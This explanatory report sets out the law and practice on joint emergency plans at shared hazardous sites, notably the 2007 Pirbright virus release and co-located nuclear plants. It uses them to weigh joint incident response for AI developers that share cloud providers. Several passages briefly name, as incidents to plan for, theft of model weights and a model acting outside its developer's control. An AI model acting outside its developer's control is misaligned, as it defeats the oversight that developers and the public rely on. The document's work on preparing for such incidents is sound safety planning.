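# Joint Emergency Plans for Shared Sites as a Model for AI Developers Sharing Cloud Infrastructure

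## What is a joint emergency plan, and why apply it to AI developers?

A joint emergency plan is a written plan in which two or more independent organisations agree who does what in an emergency that affects them all. The idea comes from hazardous industries, where separate companies often work side by side and depend on the same pipes, alarms or fire crews. Companies that build advanced AI are now in a similar position, because competing developers rent computing capacity from the same few cloud providers, the firms that run the large data centres. An accident or a break-in at one developer may therefore affect its competitors. The question is whether the emergency arrangements of a chemical park or a laboratory campus would also work for AI developers.

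Pirbright, in southern England, shows what sharing a site can involve. In 2007 a research laboratory, the Institute for Animal Health, and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, both handled live foot-and-mouth virus there. According to Brian Spratt's *Independent Review* (2007) of safety at the British sites handling the virus, they shared a perimeter fence with no fence between them, so each relied on the other's gate to keep intruders out. Their waste pipes joined before reaching a treatment plant that the institute managed. Virus leaking from those pipes was the most likely cause of an outbreak on nearby farms that summer.

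Co-located organisations work on one site or on adjoining sites and rely on some of the same facilities or responders. Some emergencies on such sites are too big for any one organisation to handle. *Chemical Hazards Risk Management in Industrial Parks and Domino Effect Establishments* (Larsen, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), a study for the European Commission and Norway's civil protection agency, describes a 2006 fire in a pipe rack in the Priolo industrial area in Italy. The rack held pipelines from several operators' systems, and the fire eventually exhausted the fire-fighting water line. A company that had planned only for a fire in its own pipes would have relied on water that had already run out.

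### The usual parts of a plan

Larsen and colleagues surveyed safety inspectors across Europe, brought them together for a workshop in 2009, and drew up a list of questions to ask at shared industrial sites. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives advice to industry in its *Guiding Principles for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2023). The two sources are fairly consistent on what a joint emergency plan should contain.

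The plan starts from the shared hazards, so each organisation tells the others what it keeps on site, what could go wrong with it, and how an accident might spread to them. Neighbours can easily miss how an accident might spread. In 2008 a power failure at a Belgian refinery disabled its flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas, and left a film of hydrocarbons over the surrounding area. Two days later a worker at another company's site was changing an oxygen bottle when a jet of fire badly burned his arm. Larsen and colleagues report that the film had probably settled on the bottle.

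The plan also covers alarm and notification, including who warns the neighbours, what to tell them, which channel to use, and who looks after the alarm if there is only one. The OECD adds that a plan needs clear criteria for when to call in the public authorities. It also advises planners to allow for communications failing and people performing worse under stress, which is one reason to keep the plan simple.

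A joint plan also sets out who is in command. The OECD wants named people in specific roles, including someone to take control at the scene, someone to run the response from a control centre, and someone to start the public authorities' off-site plan. A site with several organisations also needs to settle who has the last word across all of them. *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007), which examined Britain's rules after Pirbright, used the term "controlling mind" for the person or body ultimately responsible for safety across a whole shared site. The review team could not tell who that was at Pirbright.

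The rest of the plan covers resources, exercises and review. The resources are fire crews, water, specialist foam (which has a shelf life) and an understanding about lending them. Exercises test whether the plan works, and a review afterwards corrects what did not. One American example of shared exercises comes from FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point, neighbouring nuclear plants in New York State. In 2005 they formed the only nuclear power site in the United States with two separate licence holders. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness For Production and Utilization Facilities* (2005), the two take turns. Every two years, one holds an exercise with the state and local authorities while the other keeps in contact with them through smaller activities.

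### Cooperating, signing, and planning together

People who cite these industries as a model for AI can easily run together three obligations of very different weight.

The lightest requirement is a duty to cooperate. Under Britain's *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, employers who share a workplace must cooperate, coordinate their safety measures and tell each other about risks. Two companies could do all of this in conversation, without writing a joint plan.

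A signed joint arrangement goes further. In *Management and operation of microbiological containment laboratories* (2018), Britain's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advises those who share a laboratory with no controlling employer to agree joint arrangements, such as appointing a health and safety coordinator, and to have everyone concerned sign them. Laboratories may depart from this guidance if they comply with the law some other way. A signed arrangement may also cover only everyday safety and leave out how to respond to an emergency.

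The most demanding obligation is a single joint emergency plan. Most of the countries that Larsen and colleagues surveyed had no specific legal requirement for one, though many could impose joint planning case by case. Many industrial parks had made a joint plan voluntarily, but separate plans were clearly more common.

Many real sites fall somewhere in between. At FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point, each licence holder exercises its own on-site plan, and the rule on taking turns applies where those plans meet the public authorities' plan. Porton Science Park (2023), a laboratory campus in England, refers tenants to a campus-wide off-site plan in its operational guidance and expects their own plans to integrate with it. Anyone arguing that AI developers should "do what shared sites do" therefore has to specify which arrangement they mean, because a legal duty to inform one's neighbours is a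 weak precedent for making competitors write and rehearse a plan together.

### What AI developers share

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a developer can use those of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing capacity in its data centres. The developer is then a tenant, a customer whose work runs on the provider's equipment alongside other customers' work. Software and hardware barriers separate the tenants, so one tenant normally cannot see what another is doing.

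The management layer, which engineers call the control plane, consists of the provider's own systems for allocating machines, identities and permissions. When a developer asks for several thousand chips, the management layer finds them, starts them up and checks which of the developer's staff may use them. This requires authority over many tenants' machines, so a fault or an intruder in the management layer could affect many tenants at once, even if every barrier between tenants held. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several organisations or safeguards because they depend on the same thing.

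Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are what a developer most needs to protect on those machines. Anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it, and has no duty to keep its safeguards in place.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all suffered outages within a few hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so a company that competes in AI models was also supplying computing to others. The three outages may not have been connected, however. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue, and no public information confirmed a common cause. The outages were also temporary, with service restored the same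 day, whereas a theft of model weights could not be undone.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

AI companies already exchange some safety information, but that may not mean they are partway to a joint plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. The brief distinguishes the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one.

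| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuous, usually before anything has gone wrong | Back and forth among companies, researchers and governments | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a set definition, within a deadline | Usually from a company to an authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | While the incident unfolds | Depends on the incident | Containing the harm and recovering |

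A joint emergency plan is part of incident response, which is distinct from information sharing and incident reporting. Suppose an intruder gets into a provider's management layer and begins copying one tenant's weights. If a rival had seen the same technique a month earlier and warned the others, that would be information sharing. The formal notice that the victim later sends to a regulator is an incident report. Incident response includes cutting off the stolen credentials, telling the other tenants what to look for and deciding whether to shut machines down. The plan relies on earlier sharing, since nobody can prepare for a hazard they have not heard of. It also includes notifying the neighbours who have to act within minutes or hours.

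The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring companies to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them. Its members' information-sharing agreement of March 2025 lets recipients use what they learn to strengthen their own response plans, which is useful but falls well short of a common plan. In its brief, the Forum says the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams mainly lead the response, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies. It also lists "affected parties" among those involved but does not work out what they would do, which a joint emergency plan would have to specify.

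Proposals for closer cooperation tend not to cover what a tenant should do while an incident is still going on. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), for example, treats "incident sharing" as companies telling each other about safety incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The benefits it lists are all worth having: faster learning, fewer repeated mistakes, more transparency and earlier detection of problems.

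### The comparison as an argument

The case for carrying the shared-site model over to AI rests on four premises:

1. The parties share something through which harm can pass from one to another.
2. None of them can contain that harm alone.
3. Agreeing on a response in advance makes the response better.
4. Someone can make the parties agree, and can check that they did.

Each of them could turn out to be false, and evidence can bear on each separately.

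Testing whether harm can pass between organisations means tracing the route it would take. At Pirbright, an inspector could follow the pipe. In a cloud, the route might run through the management layer, a common power supply or a widely used piece of software. How much two rivals share depends on how the provider has built its systems, and it may be less than their contracts suggest or much more.

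A joint plan is worth the trouble when the knowledge or controls needed to contain a fault lie with several parties. At Pirbright, for instance, the institute ran the treatment plant, but Merial decided how thoroughly to disinfect its own waste before sending it there. By contrast, if a provider could detect, isolate and repair a fault by itself, it would owe its tenants only a prompt warning, which an ordinary contract can require.

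*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the fullest argument for advance agreement in AI. Developers' published safety policies state what will trigger action inside each company. They do not give companies, cloud providers and regulators an agreed way to alert one another, so in a crisis these groups might be having essential conversations for the first time. Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which players faced a catastrophic threshold but did not know where it was. Cooperation collapsed even among players who wanted it, because nobody could count on the others to contribute.

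This argument relies on analogy with other fields, and no measured comparison of AI incidents handled with and without a plan yet supports it. Still, the actions open to each party differ enough that some prior agreement is sensible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that a model's provider might revoke access, freeze further training or roll back to an earlier version known to be safe, while a business using the model might need to disable an application. Mengesha concedes, however, that organisations may file detailed plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out, and that such plans can create false confidence. This suggests that exercises matter at least as much as written plans.

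The last premise concerns the power to get neighbours to plan together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and federal and state bodies periodically reviewed the arrangements at FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point. European chemical parks often made joint plans voluntarily, which suggests that compulsion is not always necessary, but neighbours in a chemical park are not necessarily competitors. Mengesha thinks openness about intended responses might achieve a good deal even without legal commitments. For AI developers, the practical test is whether anyone can identify a body, public or private, that could get rivals and their provider to agree on a plan and then check whether they had rehearsed it.

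The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If harm cannot pass between the companies, they have nothing to plan for jointly. If it can, but the provider can stop it alone, tenants need a good notice clause. If the other premises hold but nobody has the power to secure agreement, a joint plan would make sense but not be carried out. How far each premise holds may also differ between a power failure, a theft of model weights and a model acting outside its developer's control, so a joint plan may suit AI developers for some kinds of incident and not others.

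## What must organisations that share a site agree by law?

The law mostly requires organisations that share a site to keep each other informed and to help whoever is responsible for the emergency plan. Sometimes they must also put their arrangements in writing. Rules that require them to agree a single emergency plan are much harder to find, even among the nuclear and laboratory rules that seem the obvious models for AI developers.

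### Neighbouring reactors in the United States

In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule for "co-located licensees", a licensee being a company with a licence to run a reactor. Two different licensees count as co-located only if they meet both parts of a definition. Their plants must stand on the same site or on adjacent, contiguous sites. They must also share most of these five things:

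- the emergency planning zones around the plants, which cover exposure to a radioactive plume and contamination of food and water
- the government authorities outside the site
- the emergency response organisations outside the site
- the system for warning the public
- emergency facilities

Most of the list concerns shared responders and shared warnings, which two companies could have without being neighbours. For example, two AI developers in different data centres that rely on the same provider's emergency team might meet something like the second part of the definition but not the first.

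The Commission wrote the rule because its earlier wording left unclear whether two licensees on one site had to hold one joint exercise with the outside authorities every two years or one each. After the accident at Three Mile Island, it had required yearly exercises of the onsite and offsite plans, and it later reduced both to once every two years. The wording referred to "each site" in one place and "each licensee at each site" in another.

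Under the 2005 rule, each licensee tests its own on-site plan every two years, and the outside authorities test theirs just as often. The licensees take turns in the exercise that brings the two sets of plans together, so each does that one every four years. A full exercise of this kind puts state, local and company staff into action in large enough numbers to show that they could handle the accident. A partial one tests communications and the decisions about protecting the public. In the years between its turns, a licensee has to carry out smaller "activities and interactions" with the authorities. The Commission gave an example of a rota, which begins like this:

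| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee 1 | Exercise | Contact | Contact | Contact | Exercise |
| Licensee 2 | Contact | Contact | Exercise | Contact | Contact |

"Exercise" here means a full or partial exercise with the outside authorities, and "Contact" means the smaller activities. Each licensee must also separately test its own plan, but this test can form part of the bigger exercise when the two fall in the same year.

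The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly worried about the burden on state and local authorities. If each of the two licensees had to hold a joint exercise every two years, the same officials would face one every year. The Commission also drew on experience at FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point, where the licensees had informally taken turns since 2000 and federal and state reviewers had been satisfied. This is fairly weak evidence of how well the schedule would prepare people for a real accident, since the reviewers were judging programmes and exercises.

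It also argued that the smaller activities serve the same purpose as a partial exercise, because they test the same lines of communication. Whether they do depends a good deal on what counts as an activity. The draft rule's list had included letting the local police use a plant's firing range. After comments from the industry, the Commission moved the list from the rule to its guidance and revised it. It expected the remaining duty to take each licensee about 30 hours a year, mostly to keep a log of its contacts.

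Despite its title, the rule creates almost no duty between the licensees. Each has its own plan and maintains its own contacts with the authorities. The two companies need only agree whose turn it is to rehearse with outside responders, which they could do by phone. The rule is quite a strong precedent for such rehearsals, but it barely imposes even the lightest obligation between neighbours, a duty to cooperate.

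It also comes from a single site. The Commission expected more such sites, because the industry was considering new reactors on existing sites, possibly under different owners. The original pair no longer meets the definition, because Exelon, which already operated Nine Mile Point, bought FitzPatrick in 2017. Its successor, Constellation, now runs both.

### Shared workplaces in Britain

British law has a much broader rule in regulation 11 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which applies wherever employers share a workplace, even temporarily, including offices as well as laboratories. Employers must cooperate as far as necessary for each of them to meet its own legal duties, so more dangerous work requires more cooperation. The same regulations require employers to have procedures for serious and imminent danger. Two firms in one building may therefore have to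 coordinate their alarms and evacuations, though their only duty to each other is to cooperate.

The advice to sign joint arrangements, which sits one level higher, has a narrower scope. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens gives examples of shared laboratories, such as a teaching hospital where university researchers work alongside the hospital's biomedical scientists, or a science park whose owner lets space to small businesses. It reserves the advice for workplaces with no controlling employer, presumably because a controlling employer can set the rules for everyone, while employers on an equal footing have to write down what they have agreed. In discussing workers whose employment status is unclear, the committee adds that nobody can pass on a duty under Britain's main health and safety law by contract, so employers who sign an agreement on who does what are each still responsible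 for their own duties.

The advice is not binding, but an inspector may refer to it, and a laboratory that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law.

### British nuclear sites

On nuclear sites, the law instead makes one organisation responsible for the plan. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the sites and attaches standard conditions to each licence. Its guide for inspectors, *LC 11* (2021), sets out Licence Condition 11, which covers emergencies. The licensee must make adequate arrangements for any accident or emergency arising on the site. While drawing up those arrangements, it must consult anyone whose help they depend on.

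Tenants and neighbours can comment on the plan when consulted, but the licensee remains responsible for it. ONR can require the licensee to submit parts of the plan for approval, and the licensee may not change approved parts without ONR's agreement. ONR can also specify how often and how fully the licensee rehearses the plan. Breaching a licence condition is an offence.

Inspections help to enforce the duty to consult. ONR tells its inspectors to make sure that people with a role in an emergency can perform it, which may mean asking a tenant or a neighbouring site whether it understands what the licensee expects of it. Inspectors also look at how the licensee deals with tenants, contractors and neighbours in general. At operational sites, a team of inspectors usually evaluates a full exercise of the emergency arrangements at least once a year. If a problem at one plant could affect another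 on the same site, ONR wants the licensee to consider an exercise involving both.

A second set of rules puts duties directly on the other organisations. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes them with guidance in *The Radiation (Emergency Preparedness and Public Information) Regulations 2019* (2020). These regulations, known as REPPIR, apply to premises holding more than set quantities of radioactive material. If a radiation emergency could arise there, the operator must prepare a plan. The local authority prepares another for the surrounding area where one is necessary. The two must cooperate so that their plans work separately and together.

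Regulation 15 requires the operator to consult any other employer that works with radiation on the premises, and to take account of what it learns. Those employers must provide the information that the operator or the local authority needs for its plan. Any employer whose staff have a necessary part in the plan must also cooperate, including by taking part in tests. A tenant therefore has no right to keep quiet about its radiation work. Under HSE's code of practice for the regulations, it should describe that work when the operator asks and give notice of important changes, in advance where it can.

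HSE explains that the regulations also require the operator to add up all the radioactive material on its premises, whichever employer holds it. If the total passes the threshold, the operator must assess the hazards of all the material and, if necessary, plan for them. Several tenants could therefore make a plan compulsory between them, even if each holds too little to come under the regulations alone.

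Both plans need a review and a test at least every three years. Whoever owns the plan must write a report within three months of the test and then send it to the regulator within 28 days. HSE advises holding an open, blame-free debriefing with everyone who took part. For reasons similar to the NRC's, it also allows one exercise to test the outside plans for two adjacent premises, provided that the scenario suits both and each operator tests what is peculiar to its own premises in some other way.

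REPPIR can therefore produce a single written plan covering several independent organisations, all of which must help prepare and rehearse it. They do not have to agree the plan as equals, because the law specifies who writes it. This may well be more practical than requiring everyone's agreement, which could let one objection stall the plan. Neighbours who dislike or distrust each other can still answer an operator's questions and take part in an exercise.

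At ports and airports, HSE comes closer to addressing organisations of equal standing. Where several berths or transit sheds at one port handle enough radioactive material for the duty to apply, their operators must cooperate, because material in transit may endanger neighbouring businesses. Even then, they only have to cooperate, and each operator keeps its own plan.

### Laboratories that handle animal diseases

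A condition in the licence for handling dangerous animal pathogens in Great Britain comes closest of these rules to the strict duty. HSE took over inspection of this work after the Pirbright release, according to its *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens*, and now also issues the licences. The current conditions appear in HSE's *The containment and control of specified animal pathogens* (2024). Nobody may possess a listed pathogen, such as the foot-and-mouth virus, without a licence.

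A licence holder that shares premises must prepare and carry out "suitable and effective arrangements for co-operation and co-ordination" with the others there, including fellow licence holders, organisations without a licence and temporary visitors. The holder must put the arrangements in writing and make sure that the parties exchange adequate information. It must also address, "as appropriate", the subjects of all eleven licence conditions, including emergency arrangements. For example, two licensed laboratories in one building must each have written arrangements for working with the other, and these must cover emergencies where the hazard calls for it. Breaking a licence condition without lawful authority or excuse is a criminal offence.

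This condition requires much more than talking to the neighbours, but it does not require a joint emergency plan. Each licence holder prepares its own arrangements, and neither laboratory has to sign the other's. Sensible neighbours would probably write one document and both adopt it, but the licence does not require this. The arrangements are meant to prevent an escape, and only the words "as appropriate" extend them to responding to one. HSE also expects emergency arrangements to be in proportion to the hazard, and thinks laboratories working with lower-risk pathogens are unlikely to need any for off-site effects.

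The licence also binds only its holder, so a neighbour without one has no duty under this condition to negotiate. As an employer sharing a workplace, it would still have to cooperate under regulation 11.

### Neighbouring chemical plants

Article 9 of the Seveso III Directive of 2012, the European Union's main law on chemical accidents, covers "domino effects", in which an accident at one plant sets off or worsens an accident at another. The national authority identifies plants that are close enough together to make a major accident more likely or more serious. The operators of those plants must then exchange enough information for each to account for the overall hazard in its own safety management and internal emergency plan. They must also cooperate in informing the public and any neighbouring sites that the directive does not otherwise cover, and in supplying information to the authority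 that plans for emergencies outside the plants.

Because the authority acts first, two companies cannot avoid the duty by each privately deciding that the other is too far away to matter. This may be the most useful part of the article for rivals, since neither has to approach the other and admit to being a danger. Once the authority has acted, the operators must cooperate, but each keeps its own plan, and the directive does not require them to merge the plans or sign anything.

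Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the same idea where a chemical plant stands near a reactor. It expects the nuclear licensee's arrangements to include a periodic exchange of information with the plant, so that the licensee can assess the danger the plant poses and correct its own safety case if necessary.

### The international nuclear standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards that countries put into effect through their own laws. Thirteen international bodies, including the World Health Organization and Interpol, sponsored IAEA's *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2015). It requires governments to ensure that reactor operators and public authorities prepare together. Operators write their own plans and coordinate them with those of the other organisations involved. The standard influences British sites through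 the national regulator, ONR, which has aligned its guide for inspectors with it. IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) outlines a revision of the standard, which the agency has begun preparing.

### How common is the strict duty?

None of these rules obliges independent organisations on one site to agree a single joint emergency plan among themselves.

| Rule | What neighbours owe each other | Who writes the emergency plan |
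|---|---|---|
| US rule on co-located licensees | Very little beyond settling whose turn it is | Each licensee, and the outside authorities |
| Regulation 11 (Britain) | Cooperation, coordination and information | Each employer makes its own procedures |
| Laboratory guidance (Britain) | Signed joint arrangements if no employer is in control, as advice only | Open to the parties |
| Licence Condition 11 (Britain) | Consultation by the licensee | The site licensee |
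| REPPIR (Britain) | Consultation, information, and help with plans and tests | The operator, and the local authority for the area outside |
| Animal pathogen licence (Britain) | Written arrangements, covering emergencies "as appropriate" | Each licence holder |
| Seveso III (EU) | Information and some cooperation | Each operator, and the authority for the area outside |
| IAEA standard | Coordination of plans | Each operator, and the public authorities |

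The law therefore rarely requires organisations that share a site to agree a joint plan. The duty may exist in particular countries, or on particular sites where an authority has used the case-by-case powers that Larsen and colleagues found in many European countries. In summary, where the danger is serious enough, the law makes someone responsible for writing a plan and obliges the others to help. Telling AI developers that hazardous industries must agree joint plans with their neighbours would overstate what the law requires.

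### What the rules take for granted

All of the stricter duties depend on a licence or some comparable power over the site. The United States used its licensing power in this way after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In February 2002, according to NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), the regulator ordered the licence holders of all 104 commercial power reactors to check that their security and emergency plans were compatible, review their staffing, and work out how to coordinate with responders outside the site. Inspections followed, and in 2011 the Commission added similar requirements to its general regulations. An authority that cannot grant or withdraw a licence would need another way to bind rival AI developers, such as a condition in a government contract.

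The rules also depend on outside inspectors who can examine plans on both sides of the site boundary. American regulators judge emergency plans against 16 planning standards. The NRC examines the company's plan and takes advice from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which reviews those of the state and local governments. One neighbour could hardly inspect another in this way, and a competitor would probably be refused access. Inspection also makes it harder to file a plan and forget it. If a British operator's exercise goes badly, the operator has to report the weaknesses to its regulator, whether or not the neighbours noticed them.

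Finally, the organisations and their regulator need to know what the hazard is and how to recognise it. The animal pathogen rules list organisms, and REPPIR has a table of radioactive substances and quantities. American reactors have emergency action levels, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as thresholds for measurements such as radiation or the pressure inside the containment building. Crossing a threshold puts the event into one of four classes of emergency. The licensee and the public authorities discuss and agree the initial levels in advance, so they don't have to debate during an event whether it is an emergency.

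HSE advises operators to take a "cause agnostic" approach to emergency planning and concentrate on the consequences. That would help AI developers, who could plan for the theft of model weights or the loss of a provider's management layer without predicting how an intruder would get in. They would still need to agree on a sign that the emergency had begun. This is easy for a power failure, but for a model acting outside its developer's control, the companies would first have to agree on what to measure.

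## What does the Pirbright virus release show about shared sites?

Britain's licence condition on shared laboratory premises addresses a problem that became obvious at Pirbright in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped, most likely through drains that two organisations shared. Investigators found no gross failure inside either organisation's laboratories. The virus does not infect people, but it spreads very quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. Four official inquiries examined the outbreak or the rules behind it, so there is unusually good evidence of what each party knew.

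### Two laboratories and one set of drains

The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, owned the site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health, which sublet part of it to Merial. According to Spratt, the research laboratory and the vaccine plant had developed as one unit, which is why they shared drains. The vaccine plant later expanded and produced far more waste than the drains' designers had expected. A third, much smaller company, Stabilitech, worked with the virus inside the institute's laboratories.

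Merial handled about a million times as much virus as the institute. Between 12 and 25 July 2007, when the first infected herd probably caught the disease, people in the institute's laboratories used about 12 millilitres of the outbreak strain. Merial grew two batches of 6,000 litres each. Spratt's team assumed a concentration of about 10 million infectious units per millilitre in both places, an infectious unit being the smallest amount that can infect very susceptible cells in a laboratory. That makes about 120 million units at the institute and 120 trillion at Merial.

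Merial treated its waste with citric acid before sending it to the drains. The reviewers doubted that the acid would kill all the virus in the semi-solid debris left over when a centrifuge separated the virus from the cells it had grown in. Merial's site director told them that perhaps 10% of the virus stayed in this debris. If the acid then destroyed 99.99% of that, the amount still alive would be:

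120 trillion × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 1.2 billion infectious units

For comparison, a dose of 12.5 units of this strain infects half of the cattle that inhale it. Nobody had tested how well the acid worked on the debris, so the 99.99% figure is only an illustration.

The site's safety design allowed for some live virus in the drains. Pumps sent Merial's waste uphill to a manhole on the institute's land, and from there it ran down to the institute's treatment plant. The plant added caustic soda and held the liquid for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer. The waste might still be infectious until this treatment ended, so the pipes counted as part of the high-containment area and had to be leakproof.

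The institute's engineers thought some of the pipes were up to 50 years old. A survey after the outbreak found misaligned joints, tree roots and corrosion, defects that would not have been a major concern in ordinary drains.

### Four years of letters

The institute, Merial, the research council and Defra (the government department that licensed both laboratories) knew about the condition of the pipes and, from 2003, exchanged letters about replacing them. They could not agree on the cost, the specification or how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for. Plans to rebuild the whole site then further complicated the discussions. The institute's biological safety officer tried for four years to get the funding agreed, without success.

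Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the drains, but Spratt's team found that the institute's safety officer was unaware of this. The safety officer had been campaigning to replace the pipes, apparently without knowing how dangerous a leak might be.

Anderson's (2008) review of how the government handled the outbreak, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, reports that Defra's inspector thought live virus had probably reached the drains but trusted the final treatment plant to kill it. The plant could only treat what reached it. The inspector had also noticed that the two organisations communicated badly, and had held joint meetings to help. But nobody formally assessed how much danger the poor communication added, and Defra's senior managers did not know about the weaknesses at the site.

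### From the drains to the farms

Exceptionally heavy rain fell on 20 July 2007 and got into the drains. The institute told Merial to stop discharging waste until the treatment plant could cope. The pause was apparently brief, since Merial released debris from its first batch on 22 and 23 July and from its second on 25 and 26 July.

Meanwhile, builders were preparing the ground for the institute's new laboratories, and heavy lorries were crossing the area above the pipes. On 20 and 25 July, several lorries carrying uncovered soil from the site used the lane leading to the cattle on the first infected farm.

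The farmer noticed a sick animal on 29 July. On 3 August the institute's laboratory confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, and the government banned livestock movements across Great Britain. The next day the laboratory identified the strain as one held at Pirbright, and Merial voluntarily suspended production. Defra declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but another case appeared within days. By the end of September, eight premises had been infected and the authorities had slaughtered 2,160 animals.

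Callaghan cited early estimates that the outbreak had cost more than £100 million. Anderson later put the cost at £47 million for Defra and £100 million for the livestock industry, with the cost to the rest of the economy still to be worked out.

### Which organisation was the source?

Investigators could not trace the virus to one organisation because the strains in use on the site were too similar, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), the news release on its final report. They concluded that contaminated waste water had probably leaked into the soil, and that lorries had probably carried the soil past the farm. They found no evidence that the virus had escaped through the air, that solid waste disposal had failed or that staff had acted maliciously.

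According to Spratt's review, laboratories compared about 7,600 positions in the genetic code of each virus. The virus from the first farm differed from Merial's at five positions and from the institute's closest stock at six. Those two stocks differed from each other at only one. The comparison slightly favoured Merial as the source, but the virus mutates so readily that a difference of one position could not show which site it came from.

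The quantities also suggested that Merial was the source. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), HSE thought live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, although the company had first treated the waste as required. Spratt also considered a release from Merial the most likely cause, but had no direct evidence of live virus in Merial's waste or in the soil.

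If the pipes had been leaking live virus for months or years, as seemed likely, they should perhaps have caused outbreaks earlier. Spratt suggested that something unusual had happened in July, such as the rain bringing virus to the surface or a manhole overflowing while the lorries were nearby.

### Who should have been in charge?

Spratt recommended that the two safety officers meet regularly, particularly to discuss the shared drains. Merial's site director also led on biological safety, so the review recommended separating the two jobs and protecting the safety officer from commercial pressure. It also recommended that the two organisations govern the site's biological risks together and make completely clear who was responsible and liable for what.

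The same review also recommended a fence between the two organisations and argued that, in future, each should be entirely responsible for its own safety. This conflicts somewhat with joint governance, but joint governance could apply while the drains remained shared, and separation afterwards. Separation would also remove much of the need for a joint emergency plan, so it is an option to consider before writing one.

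Callaghan's team visited the site and found the relationships between its occupants baffling. The team proposed appointing a "controlling mind", borrowing a term already in use. Either one person or a governing body could fill the role. The team insisted just as firmly that the managers of each laboratory would remain responsible for their own part.

The team also recommended considering a legal duty to cooperate. Regulation 11 already imposed one, but it concerned the health and safety of people, and this virus threatened only animals. The general duty therefore did not clearly cover a serious risk that the two neighbours shared.

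The third problem was the regulator. Defra licensed and inspected the institute, and was also its biggest customer. Spratt put Defra's share of the work at Pirbright at about 65%, while Anderson gave 43% of the laboratory's budget for 2007–08. The chief veterinary officer, a senior Defra official, sat on the institute's governing body in a personal capacity. Defra also relied on the institute in any outbreak of animal disease, so closing it for safety reasons would have hurt Defra itself. (A cloud provider that enforces safety rules on tenants whose fees it depends on could face a similar conflict.)

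Defra's regulation had weaknesses besides the conflict of interest, though Callaghan did not doubt its officials' integrity. One senior vet inspected all the laboratories working with the most dangerous animal pathogens. When Merial asked in 2004 for views on its plan to replace part of the drains, its contact at Defra replied that the specification was beyond his competence. The only penalty Defra could impose alone was to withdraw a licence, which it was reluctant to do. It had concerns about the institute but kept issuing it licences, though for shorter periods than the usual five years. The review concluded that an independent regulator with the right expertise would at least have asked for confirmation that the drains worked.

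### The second leak

The government accepted all the recommendations from HSE and Spratt on the day it published their reports, according to The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey* (2007). The government promised new rules on sterilising waste, improvement plans for both organisations at Pirbright, and inspections to check on them. These reforms faced an early test within three months.

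On 6 November 2007 the environment secretary renewed Merial's licence. The licence required a protocol showing that Merial and the institute would coordinate their discharges to avoid overloading the drain. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial released live virus into the drains again. Anderson found that the two organisations had still not agreed the information-sharing protocol required by the licence. The institute said that nobody had told it Merial was making vaccine again.

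This time the virus stayed inside the drains because the government had insisted on repairs before renewing the licence. The repairs worked even though the neighbours were still failing to talk to each other. This suggests fixing a shared weakness first and then planning for what remains, though a single incident cannot prove that engineering matters more than coordination.

Defra suspended the licence the next day. The environment secretary told Anderson that he would not approve its return until he was satisfied that the information-sharing agreements were in place, and Merial got it back on 25 February 2008. In November, the company had been able to restart production before the protocol was finished. A condition like this probably works best when someone checks that it has been met before work begins.

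The longer-term remedies had mixed results:

| Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Regular meetings of safety officers | The government accepted this, but communication was still poor in November 2007 |
| A safety officer at Merial free of commercial pressure | The government accepted this |
| A controlling mind for the site | Callaghan looked to a separate review of the site's governance |
| A legal duty to cooperate | Licences now require written arrangements between organisations sharing premises |
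| A regulator that is not the main customer | HSE took over inspection and enforcement |
| One set of rules for human and animal pathogens | Callaghan wanted this by the end of 2008, but animal pathogens still have their own licences |

The change of regulator affected enforcement. In 2007 Callaghan's team knew of no prosecution for breaching an animal pathogen licence. HSE, acting for Defra, has since prosecuted The Pirbright Institute (formerly the Institute for Animal Health). The institute pleaded guilty to breaches that had released no virus and paid a £22,000 fine.

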